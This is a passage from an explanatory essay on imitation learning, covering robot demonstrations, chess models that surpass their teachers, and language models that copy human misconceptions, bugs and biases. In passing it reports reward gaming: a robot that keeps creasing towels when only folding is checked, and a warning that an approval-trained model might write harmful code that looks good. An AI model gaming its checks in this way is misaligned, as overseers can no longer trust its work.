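The pattern is clearer by location. People began and ended 73% of the lining-up movements within 10 cm of a jar or the cup. Some of this follows from the definition, because the experts counted a movement as lining up only if it brought the arm closer to the target, but independent noise would not make people hesitate and correct themselves specifically where precision matters. The controller also affected how people moved the arm. In 75% of the time steps when the arm moved, people moved it along or around only one axis. Moving an arm 30 cm across and then 40 cm down covers 70 cm, although the direct path is 50 cm.

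These patterns matter because pooling demonstrations from many people largely cancels their independent errors but not the habits they share. This cancellation is part of how a chess model can outplay the people it learned from. If 40 people each miss a target by about 2 cm in random directions, their average misses it by about 3 mm, but if they all pause above the jar, the averaged motion still includes the pause.

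A brief pause by the demonstrator can leave the learner stuck. The recordings contain five time steps per second, so if someone stops above the jar for two seconds and then lowers the arm, the recording has ten examples of doing nothing in that situation and one of moving down. A policy that matches these frequencies will wait about two seconds on average, as the person did, but one that always takes the most probable action will stay there forever, because the situation does not change while the arm is still. Memory could help by letting the learner tell how long the arm has been waiting.

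### Giving better demonstrations more weight

The simplest fix is to rate the demonstrations and give the better ones more weight, as Tesla did with its drivers, but it is hard to find a source for the ratings.

Discriminator-weighted cloning needs a small set of demonstrations marked as expert. It trains a program to distinguish them from the rest, then gives more weight to unmarked demonstrations that resemble them. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this method put a lid on a box successfully 65% of the time, compared with 55% for cloning the expert demonstrations alone. On the task with two blocks, it succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 34% for cloning the expert demonstrations alone. Resemblance to expert demonstrations may be a poor guide when good demonstrations can look very different.

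*SynIL* (Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues, 2026) avoids labels by relying on a neuroscience finding that skilled movements tend to be more coordinated. One program measures how well a few patterns of joint movement account for the motion in short stretches of each recording. It adds a bonus for the amount of movement, since an arm that stood still would otherwise score very well. A second program turns the scores into a reward for each action, and reinforcement learning on the recordings then gives more weight to actions that lead to higher reward.

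With demonstrations from robomimic's six operators, the method raised success from 56.7% to 94.0% on the can and from 24.0% to 49.3% on the nut. These gains are less impressive beside older results from Mandlekar and colleagues, who used recordings from the same six people and reached 52.7% on the nut with plain cloning and 78.0% after adding memory. They reported the best version of each policy, which inflates their figures, and the networks differed, but a better learner may raise success as much as a better weighting does.

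The method also uses some outside information, because Tanaka and colleagues chose the size of the movement bonus by checking which value made the scores agree best with true rewards. They warn that a repeated failure can be well coordinated, while a successful recovery from an error may not be. The lining-up movements near the ice cream cup could easily get low scores, even though they helped people succeed.

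### Ranking demonstrations to go beyond the best

Ranking demonstrations can help the learner outperform the better parts of what people did, while weighting can at most make it copy them. Daniel Brown and colleagues developed the two best-known ranking methods, T-REX in 2019 and D-REX in 2020.

For T-REX, someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. The learner then searches for a reward function that agrees with the ranking, using the formula

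P(B is better than A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R is the total reward of a demonstration. This is the noisily rational model applied to a choice between two demonstrations, with β = 1. Finally, the robot practices by reinforcement learning to find behavior that earns as much of this reward as possible.

Suppose three people carry a cup of coffee across a table in 60, 45 and 30 seconds, and a judge prefers the faster ones. A reward of −1 per second produces the same ranking. Carrying the cup in 20 seconds would earn a higher reward than any of them did. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) notes in its overview of these methods that the robot can therefore outperform all its teachers. But carrying the cup in five seconds and spilling the coffee would earn an even higher reward. The ranking contains no information about spills if none of the three people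 spilled anything.

D-REX replaces the judge with the assumption that noisier behavior is worse. It clones the demonstrators, then runs the clone with increasing amounts of random noise, which yields a ranking without any human labels. This is reasonable if the clone is already much better than chance. It doesn't help with a mistake that all the demonstrators share, because noise disrupts the mistake too, and the ranking then treats that disruption as worse behavior. Both methods also need a simulator or a real robot that can practice safely.

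### Guessing what the demonstrators meant

Sagheb and Losey propose counterfactual behavior cloning, which treats each recorded action as a rough indication of what the person intended. The designer sets a radius Δ, and every action within that distance of the recorded one counts as something the person might have meant. Training then favors a policy that is confident about what to do in each situation and chooses actions within these ranges. The method needs neither practice nor judgments of individual demonstrations.

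Suppose three people in the same situation move an arm 8, 10 and 13 cm to the left. Allowing Δ = 3 cm on either side of each movement gives ranges of 5 to 11, 7 to 13 and 10 to 16 cm. All three overlap between 10 and 11 cm, so a policy that confidently moves the arm 10.5 cm fits all three demonstrations. At Δ = 0 the method is ordinary behavior cloning. If Δ is very large, almost any simple policy fits, including useless ones.

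On robomimic's can task with six operators, the method had a success rate 21% higher in relative terms than ordinary cloning, and 15% higher than cloning with memory. In another experiment, 20 people taught a real arm to play air hockey. They sometimes missed the puck, but the arm hit it more often when trained with the method than with ordinary cloning.

The extra information here is Δ, the designer's estimate of how far the teachers' actions are from what they meant. Sagheb and Losey recommend starting with a small Δ, because performance can fall below that of ordinary cloning if Δ is much larger than the teachers' errors. The method also assumes that all the teachers are trying to do the same thing. At the crate, the researchers would expect the policy to settle on one side, which is safe. But with a radius as large as Δ = 1.1 m, the ranges around the left and right routes overlap within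 10 cm of the crate's center, and the simplest policy that fits all the teachers drives straight into the crate.

Errors that people share are again hard to handle. If everyone stops 2 cm short of the target because of the camera angle, the ranges overlap most at that point.

### Learning from critiques and second attempts

A single score for an action contains little information about what was wrong with it. Yang and colleagues mainly propose using a short written critique instead, which describes how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good, and how the robot should move. A small language model learns to predict the critique from the situation and the action. The researchers then train the policy to copy expert demonstrations, with an added penalty when the policy's action makes the critique of the expert's action less likely.

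On the two-block task, critiques raised the success rate of behavior cloning from 34% to 47% and that of a diffusion policy from 84% to 88%. Switching to a diffusion policy therefore helped much more on this task than adding critiques.

A program, rather than a person, wrote the critiques from rules that the researchers had designed for each task, based on measurements such as the distance to an object and the state of the gripper, so the information about quality comes from those rules. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the critiques instead, success at putting the lid on the box fell from 80% to 55%, about the same as with randomly shuffled critiques (56%). The model's advice on movement agreed with the rules only 19% of the time. o4-mini dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

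*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the demonstrators' own corrections as information about quality. People who miss an object usually try again. Discarding a recording of this would lose the recovery, the kind of example DAgger has to collect on purpose, but copying all of it would also teach the robot to miss.

The researchers mark the moment when the person starts to correct the mistake, and train a model to estimate from camera images how close the robot is to finishing. Away from second attempts, the model learns that progress rises steadily with time. Around the marked moment, it learns from pairs that the situation was better before the mistake and after the recovery, using the same kind of comparison as T-REX. When the researchers replaced these comparisons with progress values lowered by hand around each second attempt, the model's score for recognizing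 that the situation had been better before the mistake fell from 0.74 to 0.49.

The estimated progress determines how much each short stretch of a demonstration counts. A stretch with an average rise in progress gets a weight of 0.5, and the weight reaches 1 at two standard deviations above the average and 0 at two below. On test recordings, actions that people had labeled as bad got an average weight of 0.11, whereas ordinary cloning gives every action a weight of 1.

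The method raised average success on four tasks with a real arm from 41% to 80%, with 20 attempts per task. Success rose from 10% to 60% in opening a drawer and from 45% to 95% in stacking blocks. Training the progress model took only 30 annotated recordings per task, and the model then weighted up to 200 others. Marking one moment is also quicker than grading a whole demonstration. However, the method assumes that a second attempt follows a mistake and improves on it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when the correction does not work or when people are exploring, which the passers-by at the ice cream stand often did.

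### Robots that learn from their own attempts

A robot can also start from demonstrations and then improve by trying the task itself. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, took this approach in 2025 with π*0.6, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. Its training method, RECAP, includes a model that estimates how many steps remain until the task is done. An action counts as good if it reduces this estimate by more than usual, whether a person or the robot took it. RISE, a 2026 system, combines self-improvement with a world model, a network that predicts the effects of the robot's actions.

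Qin and colleagues built their own version of RECAP's estimator and used it to weight human demonstrations. Average success on their four tasks rose from 41% to 63%, compared with 80% when they marked second attempts. The estimator gave bad actions an average weight of 0.54, about five times their weight with the marked corrections. Much of this gap probably comes from the assumption of steady progress, because a missed grasp looks like progress if the task succeeds soon afterward. The test did not include the robot's own attempts, so it does not measure what π*0.6 gains from experience.

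The robot's own attempts provide information that no weighting of demonstrations can. The robot reaches situations that its errors produce and can discover actions that none of its teachers took. It may also learn that a pause above the jar was unnecessary, because attempts without it finish sooner. It learns from the result of each attempt, which a person has to judge or a sensor has to detect. If the person checks only whether each towel is folded, a robot that saves time by creasing towels will keep creasing them.

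## Chess models that outplay the people they learned from

A robot that practices can surpass its teachers, but a learner that only copies them seems unable to. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, where they compared ways of getting AI systems to do what their users intend. They wrote that even a perfect imitator "can only perform as well as the source it is ..." They allowed that a learner might beat people by carrying out human actions faster and more reliably, because it smooths out their inconsistencies, but they expected imitation to do worse than other methods in the long run. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, likewise states that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform the expert.

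Chess lets researchers test the claim because they can measure how well both people and programs play. Everyone on Lichess, a free chess site, has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives the average rating as 1525, with 5% of people below 1000 and 10% above 2000. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% of the points in their games.

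### Better than every player in the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess models by behavior cloning on Lichess games. The models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. They are small language models that read a game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predict what comes next. Nobody gave them the rules or showed them the board, and they earned no reward for winning. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.

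The results depended on the temperature, which controls how a model chooses a move from its probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Lower temperatures favor the likelier moves, and near zero the model almost always plays the likeliest one. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. That rating gives the model capped at 1000 an expected score of more than 90% against the best players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues call this effect transcendence. It appeared only at low temperatures, and not in the model capped at 1500.

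### How a vote removes errors

Playing the most likely move is like taking a vote among the players. Suppose 40% of them find the best move in some position, and 10% choose each of six worse moves. A perfect clone that samples from its predictions will find the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. If it always plays the most common move instead, it will find the best one every time.

For temperatures in between, the usual formula raises each probability p to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

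P(move) ∝ p^(1/temperature)

The best move starts out four times as likely as each of the others. At a temperature of 0.5 it becomes 4² = 16 times as likely, so the model plays it 73% of the time. At 0.25 it becomes 256 times as likely, and the model plays it 98% of the time.

Always choosing the most common move does harm when most players make the same mistake. If 60% of players make the same blunder and 40% find the best move, a model that samples from their moves still plays the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always picks the most common move blunders every time. Similarly, a car that copied the most common behavior at stop signs would never stop fully, because nearly all drivers roll through them.

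Zhang and colleagues proved when the vote helps. At a temperature of 1 it never does. A perfect clone of k players who contribute equally earns the average of their rewards, and an average can't exceed its largest member:

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the largest of R₁, …, Rₖ

Leike and colleagues were therefore right about a perfect imitator, at least in this setting. The models that reached 1500 were imperfect imitators by design, because they left out the rarer moves that people play.

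At a low enough temperature, the model beats the best player if and only if always taking the most common move earns more than the best player does, averaged over all positions. The model can therefore blunder in some positions and still beat the best player. Suppose a quarter of all positions are traps in which 60% of players make the same blunder, while in the others the wrong moves scatter as before. If the players are equally good, each finds the best move in 40% of positions, but the most common move is the best one in 75%. Taking the most common move would beat the players as long as traps made up less than 60% of positions.

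The best move can win a vote without a majority. Suppose ten players each choose among seven legal moves, and one knows the best move while the other nine pick at random. On average, the best move gets 23% of the choices and each of the others gets 13%, so the best move wins. But if two of those nine share a favorite blunder and the other seven pick at random, the blunder gets 30% and the best move only 20%. Diversity of errors matters so much because a small group with the same misconception can outvote the one person who knows better.

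The vote can even improve on a single player. If someone usually finds the best move but sometimes plays at random, the best move will be their most common choice over many games, so the vote picks it. Leike and colleagues had this smoothing of inconsistencies in mind.

These proofs assume unlimited data and players who all face the same positions. In real chess, almost every position after about the fifteenth move is new, so the network has no repeated choices to count. It has to take the vote among players who faced similar but not identical positions.

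Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of the improvement in 100 games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by an average of 2 percentage points per move. Most positions gained little and a few gained more than 5 points, as one would expect if the lower temperature mainly removes occasional blunders. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose only from 23% to 30%. Several moves can be almost equally good, but the model was still far from playing like an engine.

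### Why the effect stopped at 1500

Zhang and colleagues think the model capped at 1500 failed because its players disagreed too little. They looked at positions with more than 100 recorded moves and measured how evenly the players' choices were spread. The spread was widest with the cap at 1000 and narrowest with the cap at 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. On this view, players rated 1500 lack knowledge that a vote among them can't supply, because hardly any of them have it.

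This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It rests on three datasets, and the measure counts any disagreement, even between two equally good moves. The measure also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. Alternatively, a rating of about 1500 may be the best a network of this size can reach from text alone. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached about the same level despite their different teachers, which fits this explanation. The model also lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries, and better teachers might not fix that.

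Results from Maia, an older chess program, suggest that the effect can continue above 1500. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's team built Maia to predict what a person of a given strength would play. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one rating range, from 1100 to 1900. Maia plays the legal move it predicts to be most likely from the current board, without searching ahead. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version plays above the level of its training games. They compare playing the lowest version to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out. On Lichess, this version has been rated 1510 in rapid games and 1446 in the faster blitz games.

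### Mistakes that players share

Maia also provides good evidence that many errors do not average out. The versions trained on players rated 1100 and 1900 chose the same move only 65% of the time. If mistakes were random scatter around the best move, the most common move would be the same at every level, and all nine versions would play alike. Each version was also most accurate for players near its own rating, predicting up to 53% of their moves. Some of these differences may reflect taste between good moves, but others are clearly errors. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a tempting but wrong pawn move that, by Maia's predictions, people stop playing at a rating of around 1500, so a vote among weaker players would choose the wrong move.

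When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. Positions commonly offer 20 or more legal moves, so random guessing would be right at most about 5% of the time. Because Maia plays the move it predicts, it would make the blunders it predicts correctly, even though it plays better than the individual players it learned from.

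McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, which they defined as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. It was right 71.7% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. For common positions, a similar network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of players would blunder. These results show that people tend to go wrong in the same positions, but not that they choose the same wrong move. If 20 players make 20 different errors in a difficult position, the right move can still win the vote.

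Newer models predict people's moves better. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves correctly, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia on the same test. Giving the model the seven previous positions helped substantially, probably because they reveal what the player is planning. Some of the apparently random variation between people can therefore be predicted from what they did earlier.

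A model that blunders like a weak player may still contain the information needed to play better. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested this on Maia-2, a single network that receives the player's rating as an input. They collected over a million positions in which it blunders when imitating the weakest players but finds the best move when imitating the strongest. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating it was imitating. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move, to choose the best move. In the lowest rating band, the network then found the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%.

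So in these positions Maia-2 blunders because it is copying people who blunder. But it had also learned from strong players, and Jiao and colleagues chose positions that it could already solve at high ratings. A model trained only on weak players might not have the same information. Unlike lowering the temperature, retraining the layer also required someone to supply the best moves.

### Voting, specializing and combining outside chess

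Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also helped several language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. This supports the idea that low temperatures remove errors, but the test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, ran a more controlled experiment. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but stayed close to the experts' level at a temperature of 1. On an average question, 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 scatter over many wrong ones, so the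 right answer is usually the most common.

The experiment worked because the researchers made the errors independent. They acknowledge that real errors seldom are, since people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions. Even then, a learner can do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose 20 people share the same mistaken belief about a law and post one comment each, while a lawyer posts 30 correct ones. The correct answer is then the most common in the data, although only one person in 21 knows it. In a simulation of this kind, the model became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts, even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts. The benefit would disappear on subjects where misinformed people write the most.

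Abreu and colleagues also tested models on questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who directed a film and another where that director was born, and the model has to say where the film's director was born. A larger model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact first. These gains are modest, but they challenge the claim that imitators cannot exceed their sources more seriously than gains from voting do, because a vote can only return an answer that somebody gave.

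*Mixture of Masters* (2026) combined chess networks that each specialized in one grandmaster's play. The combination was strongest with two networks active at a time and grew steadily weaker as more became active.

### Go without human games

Zhang and colleagues describe their result as "just denoising of errors" and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Ranking methods such as T-REX can train a learner to outperform the best demonstration, but they require information about which demonstrations were better. DeepMind went further in the board game Go and dropped the demonstrations.

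The first version of AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions in games between human experts, then improved by playing against itself. It beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts that a year later, AlphaGo Zero showed that none of the human data was necessary. It learned only from games against itself and their results. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the new program overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours. It rediscovered standard corner openings that people had developed and found strategies outside traditional Go knowledge.

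DeepMind also trained a similar network to copy expert games, which makes for a fairer comparison. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the copying network was stronger at first, but the self-play network overtook it after about 20 hours. The copying network remained better at predicting experts' moves, yet it ended up about 500 rating points weaker.

Leela, an open-source chess program that also learns from self-play, can go from random moves to superhuman strength in 12 million games. Each version of Maia trained on the same number of human games. Unlike Maia, Leela searches ahead when it plays, so the source of the games can't explain the whole difference in strength. But even the strongest versions of Leela that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested matched at most 46% of human moves, fewer than Maia did.

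Self-play works in chess and Go because the rules determine who won, so the learner automatically gets a reliable reward. Most tasks that people teach by demonstration have no such rules.

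## Language models that copy human falsehoods, bugs and biases

No rulebook decides who wins a conversation, so developers of language models begin with what people have already written. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. This is behavior cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word, and training maximizes the same kind of sum as for a car or a robot arm:

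log π(word₂ | word₁) + log π(word₃ | word₁, word₂) + …

Language models learn from text by perhaps billions of people, none of whom wrote it to teach a model. The drivers in Tesla's videos were at least doing the task to be learned, but the people who wrote the web were selling mattresses, arguing about football or telling ghost stories. Their text is also a poor guide to what they believe. People who write about breaking a mirror often mention seven years of bad luck, even if they think it is nonsense, while those who just sweep up the glass write nothing. A model that matches the text perfectly can therefore repeat a claim that hardly anyone believes.

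A language model also has to predict very different writers. Maia-2 receives the player's rating as an input, but a language model can only infer from the earlier text whether a doctor or a hoaxer is writing. Its answer to a question can therefore be good or bad depending on the text before the question.

### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely in the text a model learned from. Other errors, such as arithmetic mistakes, have a different cause. When the researchers asked GPT-3, then a leading language model, for 1241 × 123, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that predicts text better should make fewer such mistakes but repeat popular misconceptions more often.

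TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat human falsehoods, using 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of them truthfully. A person with internet access, who answered 250 of the questions at a suggested two minutes each, reached 94%. "No comment" counted as truthful but not as informative. The model's answers were both truthful and informative 21% of the time, and the person's 87%.

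Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest gave the answer that you would have seven years of bad luck. Small models did better partly because their answers contained little information, but larger models also did worse when they only had to choose between given answers.

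The questions might have been hard for reasons other than the misconceptions, especially since Lin and colleagues had dropped many that GPT-3 consistently got right. They therefore changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, which is good evidence that the models were copying misconceptions. The models also answered at a temperature of zero, which means they always chose the most likely next token, so a popular misconception could displace the correct answer, just as a shared blunder can displace a better move in chess.

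The pattern has since reversed. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now often score highest. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging by the Cover* that current models come close to the human score on the new version, which offers one true and one false answer for each question.

Some of this progress may come from weaknesses in the test. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The new version is better but still has this problem. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length and number of negations, and it correctly labeled 68.9% of them as true or false. Because the questions are about misconceptions, the true answer is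 often a denial, so a model that tended to contradict popular beliefs would do well. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also notes evidence that test questions have ended up in training data. Models probably repeat famous misconceptions much less than in 2021, but the test is weaker evidence about how they handle misconceptions that nobody has listed.

### Bugs that match the surrounding code

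Codex was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on public code from GitHub. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the company's researchers tested whether it copied bugs by giving it 158 small programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. In one condition the examples were correct, and in the other they contained subtle bugs, such as counting one item too many.

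Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, which shows that it was able to do better. The gap grew with the size of the model. Instructing Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little.

Good prediction produces this result because bugs are evidence about who is writing. Suppose half of all files come from careful programmers, who put a bug in 5% of their functions, and half from careless ones, who put a bug in 50%. Three buggy functions in a row are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely in a careless programmer's file, so the next function has a 50% chance of a bug. After three correct functions the chance is 11%, and with no earlier code it is 27.5%. A small model that can't recognize bugs would produce them 27.5% of the time in all three cases, so a better model writes more bugs than the small one after buggy code and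 fewer after correct code.

Another possible explanation is that unfamiliar, broken code confuses the model. The OpenAI researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. Confusion may matter more when the bug is in the function the model has to finish. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), several models solved 41% to 55% of problems when they continued correct code, but at most 3% when the code contained a potential bug. They solved 4% to 9% when they started from scratch.

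A model can also reproduce a particular bug when the code before it looks fine. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 bugs that programmers had fixed in public Java projects. They gave seven models the code up to the faulty line and asked them to continue. GPT-4 wrote the correct line 12% of the time, compared with 30% for ordinary code. On average, the models produced about as many buggy lines as correct ones, and 44% of the buggy lines were identical to the original bug. For GPT-4o, a newer model, 83% of the buggy lines were identical.

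Some of the difference in accuracy is expected because people had already got these lines wrong. The identical bugs are more informative, but the models may have memorized old versions of the projects, or the mistakes may be so natural that both people and models make them. Guo and colleagues compared only the text of single lines and did not run the programs. They left slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, out of the main comparison but noted that these perform well. The results therefore apply mainly to quick autocompletion by models from 2024 or earlier.

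### Who gets to cross the road

Drivers yield more readily to some pedestrians than to others. Haddad, Podnar and colleagues recorded more than 1,000 hours of video at two intersections in Austin, Texas, for *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*. They analyzed 2,767 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle, and drivers failed to yield in 13.3% of them.

The researchers accounted for factors including time of day and whether the pedestrian was crossing illegally. They estimated that drivers were 22% more likely to fail to yield to men than to women, and to Black or Brown pedestrians than to white ones. The increase was 85% for people who looked older than 40 and 113% for people who appeared to be homeless. These are all relative increases. In the raw data, drivers failed to yield to 12.5% of pedestrians with light skin and 16.9% of those with dark skin.

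The estimates for gender and skin color barely reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the one for homelessness is based on about 58 encounters. Slow walking may explain part of the effect of age. Still, a car trained on this footage could learn to copy these differences, because pedestrians' appearance helps predict what drivers do. In *Unyielding Bias* (Wolman, 2025), Chandra Bhat, who led the project, says that such a car would yield less to men, people with darker skin and people who look unhoused.

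Some researchers want to use general-purpose language models to make driving decisions. These models have learned mostly from what people write, which includes little direct record of how people drive. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested text models and models that can interpret images.

The text models were given descriptions of 3,157 real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, and were asked whether the car should stop. Only an added detail about the pedestrian, such as gender, religion or disability, varied between versions of a scene, so any difference in the answers came from that detail. Llama-3.1, Mistral and GPT-4o nearly always stopped. Qwen-3 stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text gave no gender, but for only 61% of women and 10% of pedestrians described as paralyzed.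 It may have treated a paralyzed person as unlikely to step into the road, which would be a reasoning error rather than a copied prejudice.

The researchers could not change one detail of a photograph so easily, so they had each image model predict the pedestrian's characteristics and compared its decisions across those predictions. They used only pictures for which the model's own output indicated that the person wanted to cross and that the car needed to stop. Even so, the median rate of stopping ranged from 1% to 30%, depending on the model. This test is weaker because the pictures also differ in other ways, and because a model that fails to stop after indicating that the car needs to is not yet a competent driver.

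The models' biases match those of the Austin drivers only in part:

| Comparison | Austin drivers | Models with the same tendency | Models with the opposite tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Yielded more to women | Qwen-3-VL stopped for 35% of women and 28% of men; Mistral for 98% and 97% | Qwen-3 stopped less for women than for men |
| Lighter and darker skin | Yielded more to white pedestrians | Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of people with fair skin and 0% with dark skin | SPHINX stopped for 20% of Black and 10% of white pedestrians |

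If the models had simply copied drivers' habits, their biases should mostly point the same way. The mixed results suggest that much of the bias has another source, perhaps other associations in the training text or the models' unreliability. All the models except GPT-4o were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-4o showed only tiny differences in the text test, and it could not be included in the image test because it refused to guess personal characteristics from photographs.

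### Where biased judgment comes from

Models also show some of the cognitive biases that psychologists have found in people. In anchoring, an irrelevant number shifts an estimate. For example, a manager asked "Do you intend to allocate more than 74%?" will tend to allocate more than one who hears no number. Models could acquire such biases in pretraining or later in fine-tuning, when developers train them on example answers to instructions.

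Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping the fine-tuning examples of two pretrained models, OLMo and T5. They fine-tuned each model on its own usual examples and on the other's, repeated this three times with different random settings, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model.

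Models that shared their pretraining resembled each other more than models that shared their fine-tuning examples. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning examples scored 0.028 and random grouping scored 0.014. Even 0.104 is low, so the groups overlap a great deal. Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

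Fine-tuning still has a large effect. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. Both pretrained models scored close to zero. After fine-tuning on their usual examples, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. The bias kept the same direction in most versions after the swap, which suggests that pretraining determines how a model responds to fine-tuning. OLMo's negative score means its bias was the reverse of the human one, so copying people can't be the whole explanation. OLMo and T5 differ in both design and training text, and the experiment does not show which difference matters.

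For developers, the practical consequence is that replacing the example answers may not be enough to remove a bias.

### Choosing among a model's answers

A model that can write both good and bad answers needs information about which ones people want. Developers can clean the training text, or label it by quality and then ask the model for high-quality text. The main fix has been to have the model produce several answers and let a person choose among them.

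Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made this approach famous with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. From these rankings, a second network learned a reward function, using the same formula as T-REX. Finally, the model practiced by reinforcement learning to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitating model. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result is

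P(answer) ∝ P(answer in the imitating model) × exp(R(answer) / λ)

The preferences of a modest majority of judges can outweigh the frequencies in the text. Suppose the imitating model answers the question about the mirror with seven years of bad luck 80% of the time and a mess of broken glass 20% of the time. If 73% of judges prefer the true answer, the T-REX formula gives that answer a reward one unit higher. At λ = 0.2, this multiplies its odds by e⁵, or 148, so the model gives the true answer 97% of the time.

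People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But it was not significantly better on tests of social bias.

But the judges are human too, and if 73% of them prefer the superstition, the same calculation raises its share from 80% to 99.8%. Comparisons therefore amplify an error that most judges share, much as a low temperature does.

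Judges nevertheless have advantages over the people who wrote the web. They know they are supposed to pick the better answer, they can look things up, and recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one. The person who scored 94% on TruthfulQA had an internet connection and a little time but, as far as we know, no special expertise. These advantages shrink when judges can't check the answer. The OpenAI researchers behind Codex warned that a capable model trained on users' approval might write code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful.

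Classifiers trained to judge answers can also learn to rely on style rather than truth. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize true answers using examples from TruthfulQA, where true answers tend to have a cautious, negative style. They then tested the classifiers on new pairs in which the false answer had that style. A classifier built on Llama-3.2 chose correctly only 27% of the time, well below chance. After the researchers removed the examples that most encouraged it to rely on style, its accuracy rose to 45%, still no better than guessing.

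Automatic checks avoid some of these problems, and developers now use them alongside human comparisons and judgments by other models. A program can run code against tests or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Code that fails a test earns no reward, even if the bug that caused the failure is common on GitHub. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, learned largely from rewards of this kind.

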